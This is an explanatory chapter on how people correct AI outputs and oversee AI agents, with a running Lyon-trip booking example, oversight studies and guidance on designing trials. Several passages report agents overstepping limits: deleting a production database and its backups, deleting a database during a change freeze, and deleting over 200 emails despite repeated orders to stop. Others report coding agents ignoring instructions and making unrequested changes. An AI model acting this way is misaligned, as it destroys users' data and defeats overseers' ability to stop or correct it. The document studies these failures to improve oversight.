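A wrong correction usually spoils one output. If the system saves and reuses it, it can spoil many, and people may not trace the later errors back to it. Even a right correction can do harm if the system applies it too widely. When the translator replaces *volume dell'ictus* with *gittata sistolica*, the change is meant only for "stroke volume" in texts about the heart. The editing program might instead infer that *ictus* should always become *gittata*, which would put the wrong word in an article about strokes, where *ictus* is correct.

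The program could therefore ask whether the correction should apply to this sentence, the whole document or all of this client's cardiology texts. The narrowest choice is the safest default because the translator has seen only that case. Before saving a broader rule, the program could test it on translations that people have already approved and list the sentences that would change. If the list contained 12 sentences about the heart and 300 about strokes, the translator would see that the rule was too broad.

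## Correcting an AI agent while it works and afterwards

An AI agent's mistakes may take effect before anyone has looked at them, whereas an editing program can test a saved correction on old translations before applying it. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to arrange a colleague's trip to a conference in Lyon. The agent has to find the date, buy a train ticket, book a hotel for two nights and email the arrival time to the organisers. It opens last year's conference page and notes the date as 12 May, although this year's conference starts on 19 May. The manager is in a meeting and doesn't return for half an hour.

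By the time an agent has finished arranging a trip, one wrong date can be in the ticket, the hotel booking and the email to the organisers. Changing the date on the screen won't reverse the payments, and the organisers may have read the email. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being right, the agent gets 20 steps in a row right only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

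In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly documented incidents. They argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much an agent completes between the points where a person is involved. Whoever sets up the agent chooses those points.

### Changing the plan before anything happens

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent whose long action records many participants disliked, has controls for most stages of a task. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lead model writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes by message or request a new plan, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan.

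For the Lyon trip, the plan might begin with "Find the date of the conference". The manager could replace this with "Use the date in the invitation, 19 May" and add "Buy only refundable tickets". These edits would take a few seconds and prevent all three wrong actions. But the manager would have to think of them unprompted, because the original step doesn't include a date that the manager could notice is wrong.

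*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether such involvement helps. Its 248 participants worked on six everyday tasks in a simulation, with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent proposed it, some could do both and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the agent reached the correct result.

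| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Plan and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Changing an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan helped with the currency exchanges because the original plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. People who could correct only the actions couldn't add the missing step, and none of them succeeded. Correcting actions helped with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

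Editing made the plans worse in all three tasks that started with a good one, and it significantly lowered the success rate in one of these, the alarm task. It also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly affected the results.

Involvement did not help people judge which plans to trust, either. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. Trust in one of those plans was partly justified, because the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without help. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step, so that people can see what an edit would change. In the currency task, the fault would have been easier to spot if people had seen one predicted exchange beside a step that mentioned two.

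Professional developers also put a lot of effort into oversight before an agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the same large technology company, and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. Some developers kept lists of things the agent must never delete or a file of standing instructions, while others kept the default settings. When planning with the agent, developers split the work into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves.

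The developers found it hard to know how much to specify. One said that an agent told to travel from X to Y with a break at T will write code for exactly that stop, whereas a programmer would make the length of the break adjustable. Writing instructions that cover every such point may take more time than the agent saves.

### A third choice beside accept and reject

After the manager accepts the plan, the agent may still run into something the plan didn't cover, such as a full hotel. Magentic-UI can then ask a question, but it is instructed to try everything else first. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and code. They replaced the person with a language model that could draw hints from a human-written solution plan.

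Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own and 51.9% with the simulated user, although it asked for help on only 10% of them. The simulated user also commented on the plans and supplied the final answer itself on 18% of the questions, so much of the gain could have come from those answers. A real reviewer would seldom have a worked solution to hand.

Approval requests work differently, because the agent has already chosen an action. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll down a page freely, but it needs approval before uploading a file. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a separate language model decides whether approval is needed. Twelve people tried the system on the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier. Several wanted to approve payments, and one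 mentioned emails, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to approve a change of plan they had just requested.

Magentic-UI let users only approve or reject an action the agent proposed, and four of the 12 participants asked for a third option. Suppose a manager needs to travel on 19 May, and the agent asks, "Pay €90 for the train to Lyon on 12 May?" If the manager approves, the agent buys a ticket for the wrong day. If the manager rejects the request, the agent doesn't learn why and may propose a cheaper train on 12 May. With a third option, the manager could change the date to 19 May and let the agent continue.

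An interface tested by He and colleagues let people approve an agent's action, comment on it or specify one themselves. Participants specified actions 445 times but commented before an action ran only 91 times. They apparently often preferred entering an action to explaining what was wrong, though the actions they entered weren't necessarily right.

The agent also has to use the corrected value in the rest of the task. If the manager changes the date only in the train request, the agent may still book the hotel for 12 May. The approval screen should show where the date came from and which later steps use it, and offer to change it in all of them.

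### Taking over and redirecting the agent

Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser inside its own window. The user can pause the agent, click on the page and hand control back. The manager could choose 19 May in the railway's calendar and let the agent finish the purchase. The interface reminds users to tell the agent what they changed, which matters here because the agent's notes still have the old date, 12 May.

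In the 12-person study, participants took over when the agent was slow or had made a mistake, such as looking up Monday prices after being told to use a weekend day. Their attempts to change the plan during a run had mixed success. One participant complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

The developers had similar trouble. Two said that correcting an agent during a run was inefficient and unreliable, and one of them would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The developers rarely watched their agents live, which Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute partly to the small tasks they assigned. Restarting a task that takes a few minutes is a minor setback, but it may be a serious one if the agent has worked for hours and already changed things elsewhere.

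Automatic redirection has done better on some narrow faults. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found misbehaviour in about 29% of roughly 43,000 coding-agent runs at Meta. The agents ignored instructions, made changes nobody had requested, repeated themselves or kept calling tools incorrectly. A second model now checks each run at intervals and inserts advice when it detects one of these faults. In runs that needed one intervention, the agent recovered about 90% of the time. In a live trial, engineers had to step in significantly less often.

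"Recovered" means a language model judged the agent to have stopped the fault and made progress in the next 15 steps. The final code could still be wrong. The method also depends on faults being visible in the record. A reviewer checking the Lyon run would see nothing odd about an agent that read a conference page and booked the date on it. The engineers don't see the inserted advice, so a reviewer may not know a run went off course.

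### Seeing the problem too late

Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also divided the incidents by how autonomous the system was. At low autonomy, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, as in a conversation with a chatbot. At high autonomy, the agent led the work, and the person mostly delegated, approved or observed.

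| Kind of failure | All incidents | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem was visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| An attempt to stop, redirect or hand over failed | 42 | 17 | 25 |
| People had no effective way to repair the harm | 42 | 20 | 22 |
| Whole collection | 695 | 242 | 453 |

In 54 of the 60 incidents where people saw a problem too late, the agent had been working largely on its own. These late discoveries make up 22% of all high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones. Failed attempts to stop or redirect a system are more evenly spread, at 7% of high-autonomy and 6% of low-autonomy incidents.

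Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common these failures are because the collection contains only incidents that became public. The first difference also follows partly from the definition, since a person who takes part in every exchange has less time to be away.

In one of the late cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A person or an automatic rule had to block the action beforehand, because a monitoring screen would not have helped in that time. For the Lyon trip, the agent could do the reversible work first by reserving a hotel room with free cancellation, putting the ticket in the basket and saving the email as a draft. It could then wait for the manager to return from the meeting.

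An agent began deleting the emails of a Meta director who worked on AI alignment, and continued even though she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. In another incident, an agent deleted a database during an explicit freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent treats a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request to weigh against its other instructions. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools instead of sending it another message.

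### Going back to an earlier step

When the manager returns and sees the wrong date, they will naturally want to correct the first step and rerun the rest. Magentic-UI regularly saves its agents' internal state so that a session can resume, and it keeps plans from finished tasks for reuse. But four of the 12 Magentic-UI participants asked to be able to change a completed step and continue from there.

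*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course, explains why undoing an agent's mistakes is hard. It separates what the agent knows and believes from what it has changed in the world. If an agent opens the wrong page and spends €90 on a train ticket, restoring a saved copy can return its notes to their state before the mistake, but it won't return the money.

For a rerun to be useful, the system has to save the agent's current plan, what it has read, and the state of its files and browser at each step. These have to match, or the agent may resume with notes that refer to a file that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and working environment together. The system also keeps information from the abandoned attempt, because otherwise the agent might open last year's conference page again.

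The system also needs to record the agent's outside actions somewhere that the restore does not erase. Otherwise, an agent restored to a point before a payment may pay twice. In a bank transfer example from *ACRFence* (2026), the model writes a new reference number after the restore, so the bank accepts the repeated request as a new payment. None of the 12 major agent frameworks the paper surveys guarantees that an action will run exactly once.

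Rerunning everything can also spoil steps that were right. If only the hotel is wrong, the manager will want to keep the train. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a system called REVISE that recomputes only the work a change has invalidated. This requires a record of which steps depended on which facts.

### Undoing what the agent has done

Undoing an outside action usually means taking a second action that makes up for the first, such as cancelling a booking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback accordingly. The system returns to a saved point and, for every outside action since then, carries out the opposite action if there is one. For the trip, the record might look like this:

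| What the agent did | What it must have saved | What the manager can get back |
|---|---|---|
| Noted the date as 12 May | The earlier version of its notes | Everything |
| Booked a hotel with free cancellation | Booking number and cancellation deadline | The full price, until the deadline |
| Bought a non-refundable ticket for €90 | Ticket number and fare conditions | Nothing, unless the railway makes an exception |
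| Emailed the organisers | The message and its recipients | Nothing, but a second email can give the right date |

Each entry should also include the reason for the action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously and retain memory, recommends linking every external effect to the information that justified it. The manager could then select the conference page the agent wrongly used and see all three actions that relied on it. Few systems come close, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any kind of rollback.

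A cancel button cannot undo an irreversible action. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that tried out a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. Designers therefore have to consider whether an action can be reversed when they decide which actions an agent may take unsupervised. If the manager had allowed only refundable tickets, the wrong date would have wasted some time but no money.

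### A scientist who noticed faults and left the repairs to agents

The person who notices an agent's mistake doesn't have to repair it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) records how one scientist worked with a team of AI agents during three X-ray experiments lasting more than 50 hours. The agents operated the instrument, analysed the measurements and chose where to measure next. Afterwards, language models read the complete transcripts to identify who introduced, caught and fixed each error.

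In the three experiments, 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections involved the scientist catching an error in the agents' work. But the scientist made only one fix in total, to the connection between the agents and the instrument. Between 32% and 41% of corrections needed only a clarification, such as withdrawing a wrong diagnosis. The agents also corrected the scientist, for instance when a value was wrong by a factor of ten.

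In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it, but the scientist saw on a map of the results that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. Another agent then found and corrected the fault in the program. The scientist could see the symptom without reading any code, and new points on the map would show whether the repair had worked.

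This division of labour suits faults that show up in the results. The manager could say "That's the wrong week" and leave the agent to find and change everything that depended on the date. Correcting an agent this way still takes time. When the scientist asked for a change to how the experiment ran, such as a new objective, the first measurement under the new setup came a median of 22 minutes later. The transcripts cannot show errors that both the scientist and the agents missed. It is also hard to say whether other teams would work this way, because there was only one scientist and one kind of instrument.

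### Whether agents weaken the people who oversee them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents erode the abilities that oversight requires. If so, better controls may not be enough. People have to approve a stream of requests while following more information than they can absorb, so they begin to approve without looking closely. They also lose track of what is going on as the agent does more of the work. If developers then treat these hasty approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people examine even less.

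The study by He and colleagues supports the first part of this argument. People trusted plausible plans whether or not the plans were sound, and taking part in planning made the work more demanding. But the session lasted well under a day, so it can't show that anyone's abilities declined.

The developer interviews bear more directly on the long-term claim. Developers felt distant from code they hadn't written, and one spent quite some time just changing a font size. They often took a plan as proof of what the agent had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is risky given the silent defects described earlier. They also had to review the code again after every round of changes. However, the interviews didn't compare current habits with earlier ones, and the same developers had found new ways to stay in control through planning and small tasks. The interviews are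 also not independent of the position paper, which cites them and shares an author with them.

But working with agents doesn't always make people less attentive. In the X-ray experiments, the scientist caught 12% of the specialist agents' errors in each of the first two and 26% in the third. This was a favourable case, with one expert working in a familiar field over three sessions that were weeks apart, and the third experiment involved more scientific judgment.

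The incidents suggest that many failures have causes other than inattention. The owner of the deleted database had only nine seconds, and the director at Meta noticed the problem and tried to stop it. Some of the paper's proposals allow for this, such as limits on what an agent may do without approval and automatic checks before human review. Others focus on the person overseeing the agent, such as regular work without AI, enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. The paper also suggests making people record their own view before they see the agent's, but this failed in the heart-sound trial. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months, testing them with and without the agent, to find out whether oversight weakens the overseer.

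## Testing whether an interface leads to better corrections

Suppose a team builds the translator a new editor with highlights, a glossary and suggested replacements, and the translator likes it. To find out whether the translations are also better, the team has to compare them with translations made in a plain editor. The team also has to know which phrases were wrong to begin with.

### Adding one kind of help at a time

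The team starts with machine translations like those its translators handle every day. Experts list the errors, and the team adds more if there are too few. Everyone has to agree beforehand on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that AI scribes wrote about medical consultations, and the share with a flagged fault rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

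The translators then work under conditions like these, each of which keeps the help from the row above:

| Condition | What it adds | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain editor | The source, the translation and a text box | – (this is the baseline) |
| Flags | Highlights on doubtful phrases | Translators had overlooked errors |
| Explanations | A reason for each highlight | They had seen the phrase but not the fault |
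| Checks | A glossary and links to sources | They had lacked evidence |
| Fixes | A suggested replacement | They had lacked the right wording, or time to find it |

This sequence doesn't show whether the glossary would have been enough without the highlights. If the team thinks it might have been, they should add a condition with only the plain editor and the glossary.

Each text should appear equally often in every condition, because some errors are much harder to fix than others, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with silent defects in code. Translators who work under several conditions should also do so in different orders, so that practice doesn't give the last condition an advantage.

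For every error, the team records separately whether the translator detected it, diagnosed it, corrected it and confirmed the correction. Translators have detected an error if they mark the phrase, look it up or change it because of the error, and have diagnosed it if they can state what is wrong. They have corrected it if the experts accept the final wording, and have confirmed the correction if they then check the new sentence against the source and look for the same error elsewhere. Asking translators for a diagnosis while they work would make them think harder than usual, so it is better to ask afterwards, while replaying the screen recording.

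Expensive sensors probably add little to these tests. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked the programmers' gaze, heart activity and breathing, but none of these reliably distinguished caught defects from missed ones. Keyboard records were more informative. Programmers were not typing for 62% of the time when they fixed a silent defect and 43% when they missed it, so a team shouldn't treat constant activity as a sign of careful review.

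### Correction rate and damage rate in symbols

Suppose *W* outputs are wrong before review and *R* are right. Reviewers correct *w* of the wrong ones and spoil *r* of the right ones. The two rates are:

correction rate *c* = *w* ÷ *W*

damage rate *d* = *r* ÷ *R*

If *e* is the share of outputs that were wrong to begin with, the share that are right after review is:

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *d*)

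A team that measures only this overall share can miss a loss of corrections, like the one Shi and colleagues found with subtasks.

In the following invented example, reviewers check 200 outputs, 40 of them wrong, with each of two interfaces.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected, out of 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Right outputs damaged, out of 160 | 12 | 2 |
| Correction rate | 50% | 25% |
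| Damage rate | 7.5% | 1.25% |
| Right after review, out of 200 | 168 (84%) | 168 (84%) |

Without review, 160 outputs would have been right, so both interfaces produce a net gain of eight correct outputs. But with A, reviewers correct twice as many errors as with the other interface and introduce six times as many.

A is better if the original errors are worse than the new ones. If the machine gets drug doses wrong and reviewers mostly introduce clumsy phrasing, leaving 20 original errors is much better than leaving 30. A also works well if a colleague checks every change. Assuming reviewers changed only the outputs counted here, the colleague would look at 32 changes and could undo the 12 bad ones. With B, the colleague would have to reread 188 unchanged outputs to find the 30 remaining errors.

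B is better if the new errors are worse, or if nobody will look at the text again and readers trust whatever a person has approved. It is also better when errors are rarer. If only 20 of the 200 outputs were wrong and the rates stayed the same, reviewers using A would correct 10 outputs and damage 13 or 14, leaving more wrong outputs than before. With B, they would correct five and damage about two. At these rates, A gives higher accuracy only when more than 20% of outputs are wrong.

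The team also needs to record cognitive load, for example with the NASA-TLX after each block of texts, and time, including time spent on correct outputs. Reviewers should rate their confidence in each output. The most useful figure is their average confidence in the outputs whose errors they missed. It can rise even as review gets faster, as it did with the final interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

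### How many errors a test needs

Suppose the correction rate is 40% with the plain editor and 60% with the new one. The test should have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeded errors for each condition is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

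The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.4 and *p*₂ = 0.6, this gives 7.84 × 0.48 ÷ 0.04, or roughly 95 errors per condition. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385. Damage rates can require even more outputs, because damage is usually rare. Telling a 2% damage rate from a 4% one takes about 1,140 right outputs per condition.

The formula assumes the results are independent, as they might be if 95 different people each reviewed a different error. Ten errors reviewed by one careful translator provide less information than ten errors reviewed by ten people. If each reviewer sees *m* errors and the correlation between one person's results is *ρ*, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 180 errors and 18 reviewers per condition. Having the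 same people use both interfaces can reduce that number, because each person's results with one interface are compared with their own results with the other.

The analysis should also account for differences in reviewers' skill and in how easy the errors are. Jain and colleagues analysed over-reliance with a mixed-effects logistic regression. This kind of model estimates how the interface changes the odds of a correct result, and it can give each reviewer and item a separate baseline.

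Many of the studies described above were much smaller than this. In the final Microsoft test, participants seem to have caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Even if all those judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −28 to +28 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with the new interface making people much better or much worse at catching errors.

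*It makes you think* (2025), which tested whether short challenges to AI suggestions encourage critical thinking, also reports low statistical power. With 12 people per condition, it had only a 47% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. The questionnaires showed effects of 0.45 to 0.49, but the study could reliably detect only effects of 1.2 or more. Detecting a large effect reliably would have taken about 26 people per condition. A small study can still reveal problems such as people misreading a green tick, but a non-significant result doesn't show that two interfaces are equally good.

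### Seeded errors and rare errors

The result can depend on which errors are seeded. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test without omissions would have made these systems look better. Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. For translations, the team could copy errors that clients have reported, although these exclude errors nobody noticed.

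Tests also tend to contain too many errors. People miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose. At 10%, taking a majority vote of seven students slightly increased the miss rate, because most of the students tended to make the same mistake.

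Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during screening than six radiologists did when they later read the same 100 cases as one set.

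If reviewers of AI output behave similarly, a trial in which 20% of outputs are wrong will overstate both the correction rate and the damage rate for work in which 2% are wrong. The earlier comparison of A and B at different error rates is therefore only a first estimate. Measuring at the real rate requires far more reviewing, since a trial would need 4,750 outputs per condition to include 95 errors at a rate of 2%. A compromise is to run the main trial at a high error rate, then add a few seeded errors to ordinary work for several months, as Evans and colleagues did. This requires someone to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove any that remain before the work reaches a client.

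Feedback during a trial can also change how reviewers behave. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. People missed fewer of them when half of the practice images that came with feedback were cancerous than when only 20% were. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. If the finished product won't give reviewers regular feedback, the trial shouldn't either.

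People in a trial also lack some of the usual reasons for careless work. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the system had been right several times in a row. A volunteer doing six tasks in a quiet room faces few of these conditions. Setting realistic deadlines and starting with a long run of correct outputs would make the trial more like ordinary work.

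### The price of reaching a target

The team also has to decide how much review is worth paying for. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which each look-up takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking all nine lines of a company's statement takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. This assumes that a full check catches every error, as it did for the AI reviewer in the paper's experiment. If a human reviewer caught only half of the errors, the threshold would double to 9%.

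When an AI system states its confidence, an organisation can have people review only the doubtful cases. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present READY, a method for finding the review policy that reaches a chosen level of reliability with the fewest human reviews. They applied it to 16 AI systems that answered questions about 750 medical cases, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

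The policy accepts an answer if the system's confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. If *s* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* is the accuracy of those answers and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then:

reliability = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

cost per case = cost of running the AI + (1 − *s*) × cost of one review

The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target. These are the results for two systems at a target of 76%:

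| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest *h* at which the policy still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. The reported figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. For every 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, which would take 24 hours at 15 minutes each.

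Comparing systems at a single target can mislead because some use only a few confidence levels, which limits the possible thresholds for sending cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax M3 needed 33.9%, although they were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was the better guide. Qwen needed more review because its nearest usable threshold sent many more cases to a person than the target required.

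A more serious limitation is that nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which also means that no policy could exceed 90% reliability. A trial of the review interface could measure this share, *h*, instead. Suppose 40% of the cases sent to a person are wrong. With the rates for interface A, *h* would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.925, or 75.5%. With B, it would be about 69%. Sonnet 5 would qualify with either interface, but GPT-5.4 would not.

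### Reviewing week after week

Trials rarely last long enough to show how people come to approach review as a job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 experienced graders from psychology and computer science. The graders had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One said the format of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

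The graders wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute meaningfully to the result, and have contact with colleagues and the AI. The researchers combined these requirements with a theory of work design to produce 12 design considerations, but did not test the graders' paper prototypes. Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task. This might discourage graders from regrading everything, but it would also leave no record of which tests they had checked.

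One grader felt bad about taking points away from students, so a team testing a grading interface should measure correction rates separately for marks that are too high and marks that are too low. A combined rate of 50% could mean that reviewers corrected every mark that was too low and none that was too high.

A later study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and wrote comments on its behaviour. The tutors found the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They also couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before letting them affect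 students.

In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes, with mixed success:

| Change | How it worked out |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued being able to pick more interesting ones |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| An inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments | Tutors wanted feedback more often |
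| A button to save a conversation for later | Tutors said little about it, but one used it to collect cases for discussion |
| Messages to students | Tutors could intervene more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' comments | The purpose of the work became clearer, but this happened only once |

In the questionnaires, all but one of the tutors reported a greater sense of mastery than before, and the other's rating stayed the same. But all except one rated their connection with other people the same or lower, despite their praise for the sharing page. Eight people are too few for a statistical test, and they used the new features for only about three weeks. The study also didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it can't show whether more satisfying work led to better review.

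The interface could not fix the tutors' lack of a shared standard for how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody in charge has to decide which behavior is right. Until that happens, nobody can calculate a correction rate.

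### Who feels responsible for the result

A suggested fix can raise the correction rate while leaving the reviewer with little to decide. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how such support affects people's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched videos of a delivery drone that faced ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six selectable or greyed out all but four, two or one.

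In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six options, who did not differ significantly from one another. The number of options also did not significantly change how responsible participants held the AI's developer, so those with one option did not simply shift responsibility to the developer.

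Over the first nine situations, people with one option also made significantly better decisions than everyone else, while reducing six options to four or two made no significant difference. The AI never removed the right action in those situations, so a person with one option only had to click on it. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the one remaining action is wrong and a better one is greyed out.

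The closest equivalent in a translation editor is a single suggested replacement with an accept button. Participants in the drone study could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting couldn't save the drone. A reject button in the editor gives the translator similarly little choice if it leaves the wrong phrase in place. The team could test the suggestion with and without an open text box and a glossary, then show translators an error they had let through and ask how responsible they felt for it.
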